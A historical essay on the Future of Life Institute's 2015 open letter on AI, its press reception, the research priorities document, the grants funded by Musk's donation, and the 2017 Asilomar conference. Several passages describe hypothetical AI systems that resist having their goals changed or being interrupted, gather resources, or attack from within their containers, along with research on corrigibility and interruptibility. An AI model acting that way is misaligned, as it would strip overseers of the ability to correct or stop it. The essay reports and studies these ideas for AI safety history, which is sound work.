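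Sympathetic writers made similar additions. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, whose writer had signed the letter, correctly told readers that nobody was calling for a ban on AI research, but added that the signatories wanted "responsible oversight". Popular Science accused journalists of lying about a "pretty bloodless" document, but its own article began by describing the letter as being about "building safety measures" into AI systems.

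What these writers knew about the letter's background helps explain how they read it. Its most famous signatories, Hawking and Musk, had spent the previous months warning about the end of humanity, and the BBC ended its report with Hawking's warning from December. FLI described its own mission as mitigating existential risks, so readers were likely to think of catastrophe when it published a letter about enjoying AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

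A reporter could consider who sent the letter and still read it accurately. Vice's *Artificial Intelligence Might Not Kill Us After All* mentioned FLI's mission and Hawking's earlier warnings, then pointed out that this letter had a more positive tone.

FLI's reaction to the coverage was mixed. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of its founders, told Popular Science that she was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people" who aimed to build beneficial robots and AI. But FLI's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), offered the BBC and CNET stories as "sample media coverage" without commenting on their accuracy.

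### What the signatories thought they had signed

Bart Selman had helped with the letter, so his account of its purpose should carry some weight. He told Popular Science that it was meant to reduce the hysteria that journalists were spreading and to draw attention to nearer problems. One was that a mortgage company's software might dig so far into an applicant's data that it invaded the applicant's privacy and even broke the law. He said that people give such systems fairly general goals, and that it was reasonable to research ways to make sure the systems don't achieve those goals "by something dramatically different than you could anticipate".

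Bostrom also worried about systems with badly chosen goals, but the system in his book is a superintelligence, while Selman's example is a mortgage program. Selman thought this difference was decisive. He doubted that a system could make itself rapidly more intelligent, because the difficulty of many computing problems grows exponentially and extra resources soon stop helping. He compared work on the question to physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic cataclysm.

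He put the emphasis elsewhere when he told Canada's CBC that the letter should get AI researchers and developers to pay more attention to AI safety, and that for policymakers and the public it should be informative without being alarmist. The two accounts are compatible if researchers and developers needed to worry a little more while policymakers and the public needed to worry less, but FLI addressed both audiences with the same text.

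Musk gave his own reading of the letter on 15 January, four days after its publication, when he announced a $10 million donation to FLI for research. FLI's announcement quoted him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he said he was giving the money because he agreed with them. Siegel (2015) passed the announcement on to robotics researchers in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. In the same announcement, Tegmark said he loved technology because it had made 2015 better than the stone age.

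Musk was less cheerful in the video that FLI released with the news. He said that some of the possible outcomes were severe, and that one could construct scenarios "where recovery of human civilization does not occur". Quartz's *Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us* quotes him more fully, including his conclusion that people should be "proactive and not reactive" about a risk that severe. Popular Science had just told its readers that the letter was harmless, and had to add an update admitting that it had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or had perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

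Musk sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and had spoken at the conference, and FLI released the video, so it is hard to treat him as an outsider who misunderstood the letter. FLI's vocabulary also changed within the year. In December, *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), an article for FLI, called the San Juan meeting the institute's "AI safety conference" and said that few AI researchers had been worried about AI safety at the start of 2015 "but that all changed quickly".

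Other signatories drew different conclusions from the same text. One, writing in Slate, summarised it in three claims, the last being that AI could be "extremely damaging" and needed great care. The early signatory who wrote for The Conversation thought that AI capable of threatening society was "likely still some way off" and that climate change was more urgent, remarking that for the last 30 or 40 years researchers had been predicting such AI would take another 30 or 40.

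In March 2015 three signatories played down the danger in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. Dileep George, who had spoken in San Juan, said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the general public. LeCun stressed that human-level AI was a very difficult goal, and the magazine concluded that superintelligence was therefore irrelevant for the foreseeable future. Bengio said people in his field worried instead about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it might put off investors and students, and he feared that someone who believed the claims of extreme danger "might take people like us as targets".

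Bengio has since changed his mind. In 2023 he signed FLI's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 he signed FLI's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. He signed the 2015 letter when he considered talk of extreme danger a threat to his profession, but he could sign it today without contradicting himself, so his signature alone doesn't show which view he held.

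### The fullest account by signatories

Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, the president and a former president of AAAI, were second and third on the list. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), their guest post of 26 January 2015 for a computing research blog, was mostly about useful applications such as route planning and medical research. They remarked that new technologies naturally "generate new anxieties".

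The longer version appeared that October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. Dietterich and Horvitz's *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) describes five kinds of near-term risk. AI software has bugs, and criminals can attack it, for instance by tampering with its training data. A system may follow an instruction too literally. Control may pass too abruptly between machine and human, as when a pilot must take over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing. The fifth risk is economic, since automation may be part of why wages have lagged behind output.

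The letter's two groups of readers come closest to agreeing on the risk that AI systems will follow instructions too literally. Dietterich and Horvitz named this risk after the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. For example, a passenger might tell a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car might set off at 125 miles an hour. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this theme, because in each case people have failed to tell the system correctly how to behave. They proposed that AI systems should work out what people intend, stop and ask when in doubt, and remain open to correction.

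Someone who shares Bostrom's fears could accept all of that and still object that the passenger can shout at the car and the manufacturer can fix the next model, whereas people may never get the chance to correct a superintelligence that has the wrong goal and resists attempts to change it. Dietterich and Horvitz thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what is known about the limits of algorithms, but they allowed that a system that redesigned itself might make "significant jumps" in ability. They wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the possibility of losing control, even if they thought the risks "very small and far in the future", but they introduced the near-term risks with the words "more importantly".

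Readers disagreed about whether this was reassurance. A post on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, described an earlier version of the article as "downplaying AI existential risks". The post is now titled *(misleading title removed)*.

Signatories also argued with each other in public. Etzioni later surveyed AI researchers for an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Russell, whose name stands first on the 2015 letter, co-wrote a reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The reply objects that Etzioni's survey doesn't address why Bostrom's book had been so influential.

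### Littman's objection

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, criticised the letter that January in a Live Science article, *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*. He did not dispute its stated aim, and welcomed a discussion of how to make AI "robust and beneficial". But he was bothered by what phrases such as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" implied. The press took them as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable. He wrote that they also implied that AI researchers were "asleep at the wheel, oblivious to the ominous possibilities, which is simply untrue".

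A hospital that announced "our surgeons must be sober" would upset its surgeons in the same way, even though none of them disagreed.

Littman was right about the implication. The drafters had described research on the purposes of AI as "a significant expansion of the field", which implies that the field was not already doing that work. Sandberg was more explicit, writing that one of the main reasons for the letter was that "so little effort" had gone into better ways of controlling complex and possibly self-improving systems. Littman named problems that he and his colleagues did take seriously, such as trading algorithms that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to small fluctuations. These examples show that they were aware of some dangers, but not that many of them were working on control.

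Littman's case against an intelligence explosion was similar to Selman's. Faster computers cost more and more to manufacture, physics limits how fast a transistor can switch, and many of the problems associated with intelligence belong to a class that no known program can solve quickly. Littman explained that people manage anyway because they cheat, building a rough model of the situation and accepting some loss of accuracy. But machines can do this too, and to outdo people they would only need better rough models, not perfect solutions. Littman's argument is therefore stronger against unlimited intelligence than against intelligence well above the human level.

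### The case for asking nicely

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, gave the most developed argument for approaching AI researchers in this way, and FLI funded part of the work. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) uses "beneficial AI" as shorthand for AI that is safe and beneficial for society. Baum assumed that technical solutions were not enough, because someone also has to persuade developers to use them.

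Baum distinguished extrinsic measures, which are rules and incentives that outsiders impose on researchers, from intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build beneficial AI. He thought that people had focused too much on extrinsic measures, whose success often depends on how the people subject to them react. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work, although the police rarely enforce them. But a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might increase flag burning by making it a protest against the ban.

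Baum recommended intrinsic measures such as building social norms among researchers, using messengers they respect and describing beneficial AI in ways that appeal to them. FLI published its 2015 letter before Baum gave this advice, but the letter fits it closely. Its most prominent signatories were senior AI researchers, its tone was optimistic, and it described work on AI's purposes as a natural outgrowth of the field. Baum singled out Russell's wish to change "how practitioners define what they do" as a rare example of the intrinsic approach.

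Baum had little research on AI developers to draw on, so he took his examples from other areas, such as environmental protection. But the signatures are some evidence that he was right. Etzioni had argued in print only weeks earlier that AI would not exterminate anyone, and Bengio considered talk of extreme danger a threat to his field. It seems unlikely that either would have signed a letter about extinction in January 2015. Littman's reaction also supports Baum. If one mild sentence could make a researcher feel that someone was accusing his profession of negligence, an open accusation would probably have caused much more offense.

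The objection is that FLI got this agreement by choosing words that nobody could reject, so the signatories agreed only on the wording. LeCun and Yudkowsky could both sign without changing their views. The signatures were then cited as evidence for opposite conclusions. Musk presented the signatories as leading researchers who thought AI safety important, and Slate Star Codex cited the signatures of DeepMind's founders on what it called a "petition on AI risks". Popular Science quoted three people from the same list to show that few researchers were worried.

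FLI's defenders can answer that the letter was meant to win support for research, not to settle how dangerous AI is. As Sandberg pointed out, people can support research for different reasons. This is a good answer up to a point, because a recommendation to do research matters if somebody then does it. But the signatories didn't specify which research. One of them might want to find out why an image classifier fails in fog, and another how to build a machine that won't resist being switched off. Both projects would count as work on robust AI, and the letter wouldn't help a funder with enough money for only one of them choose between them.

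## The research priorities document and the grants that followed

The open letter's drafters attached a document with examples of the research they wanted, which the Future of Life Institute last updated on 23 January 2015. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey (a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, FHI) wrote the first draft. They thanked 17 people by name for feedback, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI.

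The research priorities document opens with an introduction that repeats most of the letter, then lists short-term priorities in economics, law and computer science. These include questions such as in what order machines would take over various jobs, and whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. The computer science part has four headings, and the same four appear in the same order in a long-term part about systems that "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". A researcher who had accepted these questions as sensible for a self-driving car would find them applied three pages later to a machine more capable than its makers.

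### The four headings

The drafters defined the headings as follows, and gave three of them a one-line question:

- **Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties. "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity** means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't also do things nobody wanted. "Did I build the right system?"
- **Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. It has no question, but "Can somebody else break it?" would fit.
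- **Control** means keeping meaningful human control once the system is running. "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

To verify a program, engineers write down what it must do and then prove mathematically that it does it. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, where such a proof provides a strong guarantee against crashes. AI systems are harder to verify because designers only partly know the environments the systems will work in, and because many of the systems learn.

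The long-term part of the research priorities document also covers systems that improve themselves, "possibly many times in succession". Suppose a machine will replace itself with a successor only after proving that all the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor will likewise act only on proofs of safety. The machine then has to trust the successor's proofs. If both reason by the same rules, it must first prove that those rules never lead to a falsehood. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The machine therefore can't approve even a successor exactly as careful as itself, at least not in the obvious way. The document says it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome this problem.

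Validity concerns the failures that a proof of correctness doesn't rule out. A verification theorem shows that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour meets certain requirements. A verified system can still fail its owner if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. The drafters took an example of wrong requirements from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

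Suppose a room holds 100 grams of dirt and a cleaning robot is scored by the grams it collects. A robot that cleans the floor once and stops scores 100. A robot that dumps its container nine times and cleans up after itself each time scores 1,000. The program has no bug, and an engineer could correctly prove that it collects as much dirt as possible. The research priorities document proposed changing the requirement from the dirt collected to the cleanliness of the floor.

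This works for a vacuum cleaner because it can't do much else. But suppose an owner gives the same improved instruction to a system that runs an office building, including the doors, the heating and the budget. People bring in dirt, so the floors stay cleanest if the doors stay locked. The owner adds a rule about doors, and the system turns off the heating until the staff decide to work from home. As with the vacuum cleaner, the requirement leaves out most of what the owner cares about. A more capable system has more ways to meet the requirement, so the omissions do more damage.

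The research priorities document said that failures of validity could carry "correspondingly higher costs" as systems became more powerful, and that spelling out people's preferences might not be practical for a system that acts in many areas of life. Even turning a body of law into a formal goal was far beyond anyone's ability, it said, and the result would be unsatisfactory because legislators expect judges to apply the law flexibly. One alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do.

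"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also conceded that engineers couldn't yet prove a system to be beneficial, because nobody had formally defined "beneficial" or "desirable". The document was attached to a letter in favour of beneficial AI that thousands of people signed.

The short-term security topics are mostly about hackers. The long-term part adds "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly outside them, and defence against attacks from "within" a system, meaning attacks by the AI itself.

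The section on control begins with cars and weapons, and with how to pass a task from machine to human at the right moment. The long-term part considers machines that may have a reason to prevent the handover. A system that picks whatever actions keep the office building's floors cleanest will try to stop the owner from giving it a different goal, because the change would leave the floors dirtier. It needs no survival instinct or resentment to do so. The document calls systems without this tendency "corrigible" and says that work on them looked "tractable and useful".

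The shared headings make some of the long-term problems look more familiar than they are. Better warnings would help a driver who may be slow or confused when taking over from an autopilot, but they wouldn't help an owner whose system is working to keep them from taking control. Short-term work on validity applies much better to the long-term problems, since a good way of learning what people want would improve both a household robot and a superintelligence.

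### Older worries in new terms

Most of the long-term topics came from the literature on superintelligence, but the drafters described them in the vocabulary of computer science.

| Worry in the older risk literature | Term in the priorities document | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| The machine resists shutdown | "Corrigible systems" | Control |
| The machine gathers resources and power | "Acquisition of fungible resources" | Control |
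| People must confine the machine in a "box" | "Containers" for AI systems | Security |
| The machine rewrites itself and becomes more intelligent | Verifying systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves" | Verification |
| The machine lacks human values, so it isn't "friendly" | "Aligning" its values with ours | Validity |

The research priorities document discloses the sources of its ideas. It uses "corrigible," a term that MIRI's researchers and their collaborators had recently coined, and its numbered references list Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and at least five MIRI technical reports alongside work on operating systems and adaptive control. But a reader who skipped the references would see a list of technical problems.

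The words "superintelligence" (or "superintelligent") and "intelligence explosion" appear only at the end of the long-term section on control, the last technical section. They occur nine times there, five inside two long quotations. One quotation is from the 2009 AAAI panel's sceptical report. The other is from Eric Horvitz's plan for the hundred-year study at Stanford and contains the document's only mention of AI that might "threaten humanity", in a passage where Horvitz asks whether such outcomes are possible.

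This was shrewd, because a sceptical AI researcher could hardly object to a subject that the profession's own panel had wanted to study. For Bostrom, superintelligence was the main reason to do the work, but the priorities document presents it as one more topic at the end of the list, after others that mostly make sense without it.

### The home-insurance argument

The drafters opened the long-term part with an argument for doing such research now. Step by step, it runs like this:

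1. Some AI researchers are trying to build systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks.
2. Success would have a major impact on society.
3. The chance of success in the foreseeable future is not negligible.
4. A modest investment in protection makes sense even when the chance of needing it is low, as long as it isn't negligible. People insure their homes on this basis.
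5. Therefore a modest investment in keeping such systems robust and beneficial makes sense now.

For the third step, the research priorities document said that researchers' estimates varied widely but that few would confidently call the chance negligible, "given the track record of such predictions". The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and a reactor was running nine years later. Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before the first satellite. These are hand-picked cases of excessive pessimism, and a sceptic could cite decades of excessive optimism about AI in reply. But the third step requires only that nobody can be sure, and errors in both directions support that.

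The argument also relies on two premises that the drafters left unstated. The first is that success could go badly wrong, since people buy insurance only against losses. The second is that research done now would reduce the harm. An insurance policy states what the company will pay, but research guarantees no result, and the worst outcome in Bostrom's book would leave nobody to compensate. A smoke alarm is a closer comparison, because its value depends on whether it works.

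Whether a chance is negligible depends on what is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rain isn't worth an umbrella, but nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing. Roughly, research is worth its cost *c* if

*p* × *r* × *h* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that dangerous AI arrives, *h* is the harm it would do and *r* is the share of that harm that the research would prevent. Suppose the research costs $7 million, the chance is 1% and the research would prevent one ten-thousandth of the harm. These numbers are invented, but with them the harm must exceed $7 trillion for the research to pay. Someone who thinks the worst AI could do is cause a financial crisis might hesitate, while someone who thinks it could end the human race would find $7 million absurdly cheap. The drafters never said how large the harm might be, and to say so they would have had to discuss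 extinction, which the letter avoided.

The word "modest" prevents the opposite problem. Multiplying even a tiny chance by a large enough harm can justify almost any expense, and many people would distrust an argument with that conclusion. The drafters asked for little, so a sceptic could agree without accepting anything extravagant. They didn't define "modest", but Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind the year before, so a few million dollars for research on robust AI would qualify by most standards.

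The comparison with home insurance can't justify a large research programme, because a funder would need an estimate of the risk's probability, not just an assurance that it is above some low threshold. Nor can it show which research to fund, just as a homeowner can't choose between a sprinkler and a lightning rod without knowing something about how houses catch fire. It also gives no reason to slow down AI, since people who insure their houses go on living in them. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI saw the situation as more like a house with smoke coming from the kitchen, which calls for more than insurance. The comparison suited readers who doubted the danger, but it understated what some of the worried signatories believed.

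### Musk's money and the competition

Elon Musk's gift of $10 million let FLI act on the list. FLI issued a call for proposals in January 2015 and later reprinted it in full in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The call includes the four headings but is much blunter than the letter. In it, FLI mentioned concerns about humans "being replaced on the job market and perhaps altogether". It also described the creation of human-level or superhuman AI as the biggest event in human history, adding that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks." FLI had left this warning, which dates from 2014, out of the open letter.

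FLI wrote its call for grant proposals for different readers. The researchers who applied wanted money and would accept a frightening sentence to get it.

FLI promised priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could qualify by working on advanced AI directly, or on near-term problems whose solutions were "likely to be important first steps" towards long-term ones. FLI also wanted projects that ordinary funders would pass over. It warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the US military's research agency.

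The first proposals were due on 1 March. By the end of that month, the Future of Life Institute (2015) had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July, the institute named 37 winning teams, about one in eight applicants, after what Tegmark (2015) called "a grueling expert review" in *And the winners are…*. The winners were to share about $7 million over up to three years, though the institute's programme page now gives the total as $6.5 million.

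The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre under Bostrom and made up more than a fifth of the money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the centre would develop policies for governments and industry, and would focus explicitly on AI systems that "exceed human capabilities in most domains of interest". Four grants for conferences and education totalled just under $450,000, and the other 32 projects received an average of around $160,000 each.

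Six of the grant winners had helped with the priorities document, and so had helped to define the subject they were then funded to study. Russell had co-written the document, and Tom Dietterich, David Parkes, Heather Roff, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman had commented on it. FLI did use outside reviewers, and in a small field the people who know enough to draw up a research agenda are often the best able to carry it out.

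FLI made the announcement in the week that a new *Terminator* film opened. Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario wasn't that it would happen, but that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". This time the press followed his framing. Vanian's (2015) article for Fortune, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, began with Musk's and Hawking's fears of disaster for humanity, then assured readers that the disasters were "more practical in nature". Its first example was a robot that runs a red light, which raises the question of who should get the ticket. In the same article, Dewey, who was overseeing the grants for FLI, compared AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. His comparison suggests a much larger accident than a traffic offence.

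### Why Open Philanthropy joined in

The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder set up by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, gave $1,186,000 of the $7 million and published its reasons in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It called its own cause "risks from artificial intelligence", without using the word "beneficial", and had made it a priority within its programme on global catastrophic risks. It feared misuse or "catastrophic accidents" once AI systems could match people at a wide range of tasks.

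Open Philanthropy's first reason for the grant was that the good proposals would cost more than the $6 million limit on Musk's contribution to this round. The terms of his gift also required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years, so a one-year project would use up money from the first year and leave the later years' money idle. Open Philanthropy's contribution made it possible to fund shorter projects, and its staff persuaded several applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

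The other reason was that Open Philanthropy wanted the academics who applied to feel that it had been worth their time. It considered this the first competition to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and worried that talented people might lose interest in the subject if they were rejected. It had little idea which research would prove useful once AI became dangerous, so it welcomed a wide range of approaches. The priorities document suited this strategy well, because it gave researchers from many specialities work they already knew how to do.

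Open Philanthropy was impressed that FLI had organised a conference, found a donor and run a competition in about six months with volunteers. But it complained that when its own staff read the first-round proposals, they found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's estimate had implied. It also thought FLI had been less frank about problems because FLI was asking it for money while advising it on how to spend that money.

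FLI had also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because of the pressure to keep budgets low. It thought their withdrawal might help explain why deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. This gap was unfortunate because deep learning was the main reason researchers had begun to take human-level AI more seriously.

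Open Philanthropy disclosed personal and professional ties that kept it from being a neutral judge, so its criticisms of FLI are more credible than its praise. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of one of the GiveWell analysts who worked on the grant. MIRI's former executive director had joined GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. So few people worried about superintelligence in 2015 that a funder interested in their work would probably know many of them.

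### What the grants paid for

FLI published summaries of all 37 projects, and technical abstracts for most, so they can be sorted by what the applicants wrote. A project counts as long-term here if its text is mainly about AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability, or about preparing people to deal with such AI. It counts as mixed if the text links other work to far more capable or general AI, and as near-term if the text makes no such link.

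| Group | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 10 | Bostrom's policy centre; Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on aligning powerful AI; Ramana Kumar on machines that modify themselves |
| Mixed | 7 | Russell and Owain Evans, separately, on learning what people want; Paul Christiano on human oversight; Michael Webb on taxes during a shift to full automation |
| Near-term | 20 | Peter Asaro on legal liability; Roff on autonomous weapons; Michael Wellman on trading algorithms; Manuela Veloso on robots that explain their actions |

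Some of these are close calls. Asaro's project is about the law of liability, but the abstract mentions systems that "supersede current capabilities". Kaj Sotala, who planned to teach machines human-like concepts so that they could respect human values, does not say how capable the machines would be. If both were in the mixed group, the near-term group would shrink to 18 but still be the largest. Counting by money would favour the long-term group more because of Bostrom's centre, though other long-term projects were tiny. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310 for research on when human-level AI might arrive, enough for one part-time researcher for a year.

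More than half of the projects had no stated connection to the danger that had led Musk to give the money. This can be read as people worried about that danger paying for a great deal of ordinary computer science and some law. The rules allowed this because near-term work could qualify as a first step, and almost anything that makes software more reliable is arguably a first step towards making very powerful software reliable.

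Open Philanthropy, however, cared mainly about advanced AI, and it named several kinds of research as especially promising. Its examples for three of them were Veloso's work on explanations, Dietterich's on systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and Stefano Ermon's on reasoning with guaranteed accuracy, all of which are in the near-term group. It also singled out Russell, Evans and Christiano, who are in the mixed group. A project's summary shows how the applicant chose to describe the work, and is therefore a poor guide to whether the work will matter for a superintelligence.

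Selman received a grant from Musk's programme for a proposal to estimate whether superhuman cognition was feasible, using the same theory of computing problems on which he had based his doubts about an intelligence explosion. In his project summary, he also claimed a "general consensus" among AI researchers that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, though few of his colleagues were giving such early dates in public. Grant applicants had an obvious reason to stress urgency, and signatories talking to reporters had a reason to play it down.

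### What came of them

A few of the projects brought old worries about superintelligence into mainstream research. Russell's group at Berkeley published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016 at NIPS, a major machine learning conference. The paper describes a game in which a person and a robot both score points for getting what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot does best by watching and learning while the person teaches it. This is a direct attempt to solve the vacuum cleaner problem, because nobody has to write down everything the person wants in advance.

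The Future of Life Institute also lists *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, among the programme's results. Armstrong and Orseau asked how people can interrupt a learning system repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Their paper, presented at an established AI conference, used definitions and proofs to study machines that resist their off switches, which a few years earlier had been a subject for philosophers and film-makers.

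Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme about a year and a half after the projects began and repeated FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The figure for papers seems too high, because FLI's own list of publications has 43 entries, including several working papers and a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants.

Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and found nine others promising enough that they might have funded them directly. They probably wouldn't have chosen six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and had long taken AI risk seriously. The reviewers thought these people would probably have done similar work anyway. Dewey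 had moved to Open Philanthropy by then and supplied many of these judgements, so he was partly assessing a programme he had helped to run.

If the people already worried about superintelligence would have continued their work without the grants, the money made the most difference among researchers new to the subject. The priorities document was meant for these newcomers, but they were also the people most able to relabel their existing work. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers continue with work they would have done anyway. The reviewers named no examples, to avoid harming anyone's reputation. A broad definition of robust AI made it easy for newcomers to join the field, but hard for funders to tell which of them had only relabeled their work.

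There were also signs of influence outside the programme. An NSF official contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for language similar to FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. The reviewers thought the interest around the grants might also have contributed to a DARPA programme on explainable AI, but they had no evidence of a direct link. Two years earlier, FLI had told applicants that its projects would generally not suit either agency.

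The Future of Life Institute was already claiming a wider success in its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Under the heading "The Beneficial AI Movement Is Growing", the report credited the conference, the open letters and the grants for this growth.

In March 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000, this time for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* praised the San Juan conference for attracting prominent people who had shown no previous interest in AI safety and for apparently leading many of them to take it more seriously. Open Philanthropy was less sure about FLI's other plans, which included a news service and a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons. FLI had brought "attention and credibility" to the risks of AI, but Open Philanthropy doubted that other causes needed the same. It had more confidence in FLI's plan for a second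 conference on AI safety, which FLI expected to cost at least $150,000.

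## How the Asilomar Principles were drafted and voted on

The 2015 open letter recommended research but offered no rules for building or using AI. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to find some at its second conference, held at Asilomar, California, from the evening of 5 January 2017 to lunchtime on 8 January. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says the purpose was to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist", for AI.

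### The guests and the programme

FLI's conference page, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), names 156 people and marks one more in the group photograph with a question mark. That is about twice as many as in San Juan. The list omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who gave a talk, so the true number was slightly higher.

Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who had missed the first conference, appeared on stage at this one, as did Andrew Ng. Of the sceptics journalists had quoted most often, only Rodney Brooks is missing from the guest list. The guests also included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, an arms campaigner from Human Rights Watch and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex recalls sharing a car from the airport with two computer science professors,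 the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector.

For two days before the conference, the winners of FLI's 2015 grants presented their work at a technical workshop. They spoke about teaching human values to machines, verifying systems that modify themselves, keeping control of AI and governing it. One panel discussed whether self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. According to Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi joked that the meetings had become boring, so FLI had clearly succeeded in founding a research field.

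The boredom was useful to FLI because the organisers could now show the kind of research they had only been able to propose in San Juan. Viktoriya Krakovna summarised the workshop on the first morning of the main conference, and her slides, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017), included the line "Awesome people working on these problems right now!" Bart Selman, who again served on the organising committee, said in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he had seen "serious technical research" at the workshop and much more agreement at the conference than two years earlier.

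FLI kept the four themes of 2015 and again scheduled the most contested one just before the banquet. The San Juan session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" and the Asilomar session "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" The new title was easier for doubters to accept, since a superintelligence might arrive slowly, without an explosion. Nine people sat on the main panel: Selman, Hassabis, Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris.

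Tegmark, who moderated, reported that all nine panelists agreed that superintelligence would probably come and that safety research was important. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the profession thought, because LeCun and Etzioni, who had been on that morning's panel about human-level AI, were not on this one. Selman's agreement is more informative than the others', since in 2015 he had said that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry".

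### From a pile of reports to 23 principles

By late 2016, several organisations had published opinions on how people should develop AI. They included the White House, Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and the Partnership on AI, a new industry group. Lucas Perry, who worked at FLI, read all their reports and extracted the opinions. In a series of long conference calls, the FLI team then grouped similar opinions together and removed what Tegmark called "redundant bureaucratic verbiage". They also added unpublished opinions that people had expressed in talks and elsewhere.

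The philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended, compared the process to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. He said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that this was why he supported the principles. The comparison makes FLI's process sound slightly more systematic than it was. Researchers doing a meta-analysis normally state in advance which studies they will include and how they will combine them. FLI's team had to judge which opinions were similar enough to merge and which informal remarks were influential enough to include.

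In December 2016, FLI sent its list to the people who were coming to Asilomar, asked for improvements and additional principles, and revised the list significantly in response. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. They suggested new principles, refined existing ones and wrote competing versions of several. The organisers compiled the results and surveyed all the attendees on how much they supported each version of each principle.

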